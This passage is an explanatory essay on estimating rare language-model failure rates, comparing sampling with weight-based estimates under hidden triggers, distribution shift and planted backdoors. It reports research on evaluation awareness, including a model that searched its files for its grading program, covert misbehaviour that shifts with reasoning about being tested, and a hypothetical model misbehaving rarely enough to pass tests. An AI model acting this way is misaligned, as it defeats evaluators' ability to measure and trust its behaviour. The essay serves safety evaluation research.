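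For common failures, even a simple prediction from related models can be useful. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the average rate for a dataset would predict a new model's rate with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. At a rate of 53%, naive sampling needs about 210 independent trials of the new model to match that precision. However, finding the average first requires testing many other models.

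### Bounds, explanations and numbers

Only the last of these methods gives a number for a particular model, and it depends on sampled trials of other models.

| Basis for the claim | What it gives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | A rate above zero | Sampling without truncation |
| A trigram model's two-word memory | A lower bound of 50% | The two example prompts, equally common |
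| Facts seen once in training | A lower bound on factual errors | Arbitrary facts and a calibrated model |
| Wolf and colleagues' theorem | A prompt that triggers the behaviour | Their framework and a finite initial probability |
| Benchmarks that reward guessing | An explanation of why errors persist | Training that aims for high scores |
| Failure rates of related models | A number with a margin of error | Trials of those models and a new model like them |

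None of these gives a useful upper bound on a language model's failure rate. A developer would need such a bound to show that a model is safe. Although Meta built Code World Model and had access to its architecture, data and weights, it still assessed the model's undesirable propensities before release by running it on test prompts, and it reported average rates with 95% confidence intervals.

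## Whether tested prompts stand for untested ones

Estimating a failure rate from sampled trials works only if the tested prompts represent the untested ones. This condition is hardest to meet when the model has a hidden trigger.

### A trigger in one prompt in a trillion

Suppose a model always fails when its prompt contains a certain trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a combination of details, and never fails otherwise. If the trigger appears in one in a trillion prompts in the class that the evaluator tests, the model's failure rate on that class is $10^{-12}$.

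A million trials have a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. The evaluator will almost certainly count no failures and, by the rule of three, report an upper bound of three in a million, which is correct. If users sent a billion such prompts a day, the model would fail about once every 1,000 days.

Then the prompts change, perhaps because a news event puts the trigger into 1% of them. The failure rate is now at least 1%, ten billion times higher than before, although the model is the same and the evaluator was right about the original class of prompts.

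Deducing the rate from the weights would not have given a warning either, because a perfect estimate for the original class is $10^{-12}$, which looks even more reassuring than three in a million.

A tiny rate is still worth knowing, because it limits the damage that a change of prompts can do. If no prompt is more than $M$ times as common in the new class $D'$ as in the old class $D$, then

$$R'=\sum_x D'(x)\,Q(x)\le M\sum_x D(x)\,Q(x)=MR.$$

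After a million clean trials, the evaluator knows only that $R$ is probably below three in a million. If $M=10$, the new rate is then at most 0.003%, but if $M$ is a million, it could be anything. An accurate estimate of $10^{-12}$ would guarantee a new rate of at most one in a million even when $M$ is a million. In the example, $M$ is $10^{10}$, so the limit is 1%, which is the rate that actually occurs. Hilton gives distribution shift, a change in which prompts arrive, as the main reason to study such small probabilities. If the new class includes prompts that could never occur in the old one, $M$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

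### Estimating for prompts nobody can write

A weight-based estimator could also recalculate the failure rate for a new class of prompts, including one where the trigger is more common. The evaluator would have to describe the class, but wouldn't have to write a prompt that causes the failure.

Hilton's example is a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and behaves well until it is. An evaluator could test it with fake newspaper articles from 2032, but an intelligent model might detect inconsistent details. Hilton suggests randomising details the evaluator can't predict, such as the president's name, so that a few of the articles are convincing by chance.

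Suppose the model checks three details in an article and fails only when all three match what it is looking for. If the evaluator picks each detail at random from 1,000 options, and the model accepts only one option for each, all three match in one article in a billion. Sampling would take about a billion articles to produce one failure, while an estimator that found the three checks inside the network could multiply three probabilities of 0.001. Assuming independence is safer here than usual, because the evaluator chose the details independently. Finding the checks is the hard part, and no published estimator can yet do it in a language model.

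At Hilton's talk, someone asked why the failure rate on ordinary prompts should be evidence about a more adversarial class of prompts. He replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since somebody has to think of plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a very good answer. Randomising makes the job easier because the evaluator only has to specify a class that contains a convincing case, without finding the case itself.

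The Alignment Research Center also considers adding noise to ordinary prompts. With enough noise, every string is equally likely, so the resulting class of prompts contains any trigger that exists. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 20-token trigger would have a probability of $10^{-100}$ at any given place in the prompt. Most failures in such a class would also occur on gibberish that no user would send.

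Neither idea covers a model that fails only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will eventually solve. The Center hopes to handle this case by understanding future prompts as well as the model does, which is a much larger task than analysing the network.

### When real use is the trigger

The trigger could also be any sign that the model is in real use rather than a test. Such a trigger would be missing from every test but common after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes this kind of trigger possible.

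In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the results. In an experimental training run, the share of test runs with such reasoning rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. The late model also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed reasoning about evaluation and decreased when they inserted it.

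Mentions of a test in 20.6% of runs would, on their own, distort a failure rate only modestly. The true rate would be $1/0.794$, or 1.26, times the measured one if the model never fails when it mentions a test, behaves as it would in real use the rest of the time, and mentions tests no more often on risky prompts than on others. The greater worry, which Hobbhahn also raises, is that the model may recognize a test in some of the other 79.4% of runs without saying so.

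Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in six open-weight models. In every model, activations at some layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. How test-like a prompt looked in the activations barely predicted whether the reply mentioned a test. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in many other ways, so separating them doesn't prove that a model believes it is in a test. But counting explicit mentions is a poor measure of what the network represents. Heidari and colleagues also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

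Studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier work linked models' spontaneous mentions of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores, and altering the relevant activations changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, and another study that found stated awareness had a limited effect.

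A model's compliance can rise or fall when its reasoning mentions a test, depending on what the test seems to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) divides Qwen3-32B's mentions of a test into those about its abilities and those about its safety. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it mentioned a test of its limits. Inserting each kind of mention into reasoning that had lacked it moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. A model that takes a harmful request for an ability test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

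*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the clearest effect, in a model that researchers trained to behave differently when tested and to include a marker in its output when it does. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker's rate almost to zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The result shows that a model can behave differently when tested, but it gives little evidence of how common this is in ordinary models.

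No single correction factor would fit all these results. Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often attempted attacks in UK AISI's tests even though it usually wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

### The sampler's replies

Someone who favours sampling can answer that these are faults in particular tests and that better tests would remove them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this. Among open-weight models in simulated workplaces, awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

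The most realistic prompts are ones that users have already sent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers used conversations from earlier releases to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they made their predictions before seeing the outcomes, which directly tested whether sampled prompts represent later ones. They left out conversations with file attachments, so the results best represent the remaining traffic. No matter how many conversations they used, their sample would not include a trigger that occurs only in attached files. It would almost certainly also lack a trigger that occurs in one in a trillion conversations.

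Sampling can also continue after release. If the trigger spreads to 1% of prompts, a judge that checks 299 random conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The evaluator doesn't have to anticipate the change or know what caused it. This works well for failures that a developer can tolerate for a day or two, but it doesn't help when even one failure would be a catastrophe.

Finally, a sampler can test a deliberately shifted class of prompts. The million ordinary trials provide almost no evidence about prompts with the trigger, but an evaluator who suspects the trigger can put it in every prompt, and the first trial will fail. If the evaluator also knows that the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a trillion, multiplying that frequency by the failure rate on prompts with the trigger gives $10^{-12}$ after a handful of trials. Sampling can therefore measure extremely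 small rates when the evaluator knows which prompts to test and how often they occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* retains a role for such stress tests because real traffic provides little evidence about situations that hardly ever arise.

Even perfectly realistic tests can miss a model that misbehaves at random. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model unable to tell tests from real use could do this rarely enough to pass testing. If it misbehaved with probability $10^{-8}$ on every prompt, it would have a 99% chance of passing a million trials, and would then fail about ten times a day at a billion queries a day. The tested prompts represent the untested ones perfectly in this case, but there are too few of them to make a failure likely during testing.

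### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The worst case for the structural account is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and the bank's accuracy tests would still give normal results.

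They prove that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable, assuming that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution, as cryptographers generally do. Their theorems differ in what the detector can see:

- **Black-box access.** A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.
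- **White-box access.** For some simple learning methods, nobody can feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one even with all the weights and the training data.

The white-box theorem covers a training method called random Fourier features and a similar one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It doesn't cover transformers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors. The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer, so it gives no reason to think ordinary training produces these backdoors by accident.

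Under the theorem, weight-based estimates can still be accurate for the original prompt class, because backdoored inputs are so rare there that the clean and backdoored models have almost the same failure rate. The theorem rules out the other advantage of these estimates, which is re-estimating the failure rate for a class where the trigger is common. A fast estimator that gave noticeably different answers for the two models could be used to detect the backdoor, and no fast detector exists. Without the key, the evaluator also can't describe the class where the trigger is common.

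The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. An attacker alters a function on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including a trigger chosen at random, and a defender has to recognise the trigger. With unlimited computation, the defender can be confident of winning only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. With 8 billion parameters and a trigger in one prompt in a trillion, $\varepsilon d$ is about 0.008, so recognition would be possible in principle.

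The defender's winning strategy is to train several new models on the suspect model's answers and take a vote among them. The new models rarely see the trigger in training, so they learn the original behaviour, and their answers differ from the suspect's when the trigger appears. The Center doubts that this would work on a deceptive model, because that model's trigger would come from its own reasoning rather than a random draw. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic limits on computation can do almost no better than guess when the attacker may use any circuit of practical size.

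### Watching the training

The obstacle in these results is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that any algorithm can be obfuscated, including a neural network. An evaluator with the obfuscated weights would learn no more than someone who could only run the model, so the weights would provide no basis for a structural account. ARC accepts that analysing finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case.

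ARC responds with its existing plan to record a network's structure during training. The secret has to enter the network at some point, and an evaluator with the attacker's key could easily tell the two functions apart. ARC believes this kind of monitoring is necessary for an estimate that a model can't fool.

The reply works for a developer that trains its own models, but not for a customer that receives finished weights, like the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm. Their white-box backdoors can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those numbers too, and producing it would take much more work than the training. The proof also wouldn't help a customer that relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

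Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to worry less about backdoors planted by data poisoning, a common method in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. If the rule for recognising the trigger enters the model only through the labels on those examples, training has to learn the rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too by rerunning the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

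But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a million clean trials don't supply any. If the attacker used 100 triggered examples, a defender would need to draw about $10^{14}$ ordinary prompts to collect as many. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide representative examples, and that reconstructing a trigger is a different problem from noticing that one exists.

### The prompts still come from samples

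Even a complete understanding of a network would leave part of the failure rate unknown. Suppose an evaluator proves that the model fails whenever a certain trigger is in the prompt and never otherwise. The failure rate then equals the trigger's frequency, which depends on what users send, not on the weights. To show by counting that this frequency is below one in a trillion, the evaluator would need about three trillion prompts, none containing the trigger. The evaluator would at least know what to search for, and the developer could block it.

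ARC accepts that an evaluator has to learn the distribution of prompts from samples, but thinks deduction can make better use of those samples. In its simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The evaluator estimates the mean from samples, then calculates the rest.

For rare failures the gain could be large. Suppose each prompt is reduced to a single number, these numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model fails when the number exceeds 5. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is about one in 3.5 million. With 10,000 sampled prompts, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.01, which makes the calculated failure rate wrong by about 5%. Counting failures in the same sample would give an estimate of zero 99.7% of the time.

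The calculation works only if the curve is still normal that far into the tail. A rare second kind of prompt, absent from the sample, would make the estimate wrong, as it would an extrapolation from observed risks. ARC's argument that nothing has optimised the outside world to fool an evaluator is also weak when prompts come from attackers, who choose them because they make the model fail.

### What carries over after a change

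The two accounts make different demands when the model or its use changes.

| Change | Results of the old trials | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tested prompts arrive in new proportions | Reweight them | Recalculate with the new proportions |
| A new kind of prompt appears | No information about it | Recalculate, if the evaluator can describe it |
| The temperature changes | Reweight with token probabilities, or repeat | Recalculate from the same logits |
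| The developer fine-tunes the model | Repeat on the new model | Repeat on the new weights, with a record of the new training |

The structural account has its clearest advantage when the temperature changes. Suppose the reply to a prompt depends on one choice between two tokens, and the refusal token's logit is 14 higher than the harmful one's. At temperature 1 the risk is one in 1.2 million, and 100,000 trials would probably show no failure. The gap is divided by the temperature, so at temperature 2 it is 7 and the risk is about one in 1,100. Anyone who can read the logits can predict this thousandfold rise without running another trial. The trigger model fails with certainty at any temperature, so neither account predicts a change for it.

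A failure rate estimated before fine-tuning can't be relied on afterward, since even the training seed can change the rate. But ordinary fine-tuning data would almost never contain the trigger, so the model might still respond to it the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their black-box backdoors can survive ordinary further training. Sampling would find no failures before or after fine-tuning, but someone who had found the trigger's mechanism in the weights could check whether it was still there.

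These differences suggest an experiment in which one team trains many small language models, plants triggers of known frequency in half of them, and keeps the triggers secret. Samplers and weight-based estimators would get equal amounts of computation and predict each model's failure rate on the original prompts, on a class of prompts where the trigger is common, at a higher temperature, and after fine-tuning. Results on the original prompts alone would barely separate the two methods, since a guess of "almost zero" would be nearly right for every model. If the weight-based estimates identified the models with triggers and predicted their failure rates on the prompts where the trigger is common, while the samplers saw no failures, the result would support the structural account's main claim. If they did no better than the samplers, the claim would remain unproven.

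The estimators should receive a record of the training for some models and only the finished weights for others. If they succeed only with the record, that would support ARC's view that the training must be watched. Forecasts like OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 similarly test the sampling-based account, because the predicted rate is fixed before the real prompts arrive. Repeated accuracy would justify trusting samples for failures common enough to be counted, but the forecasts would look just as accurate if a model had a trigger that appeared in one prompt in a trillion.
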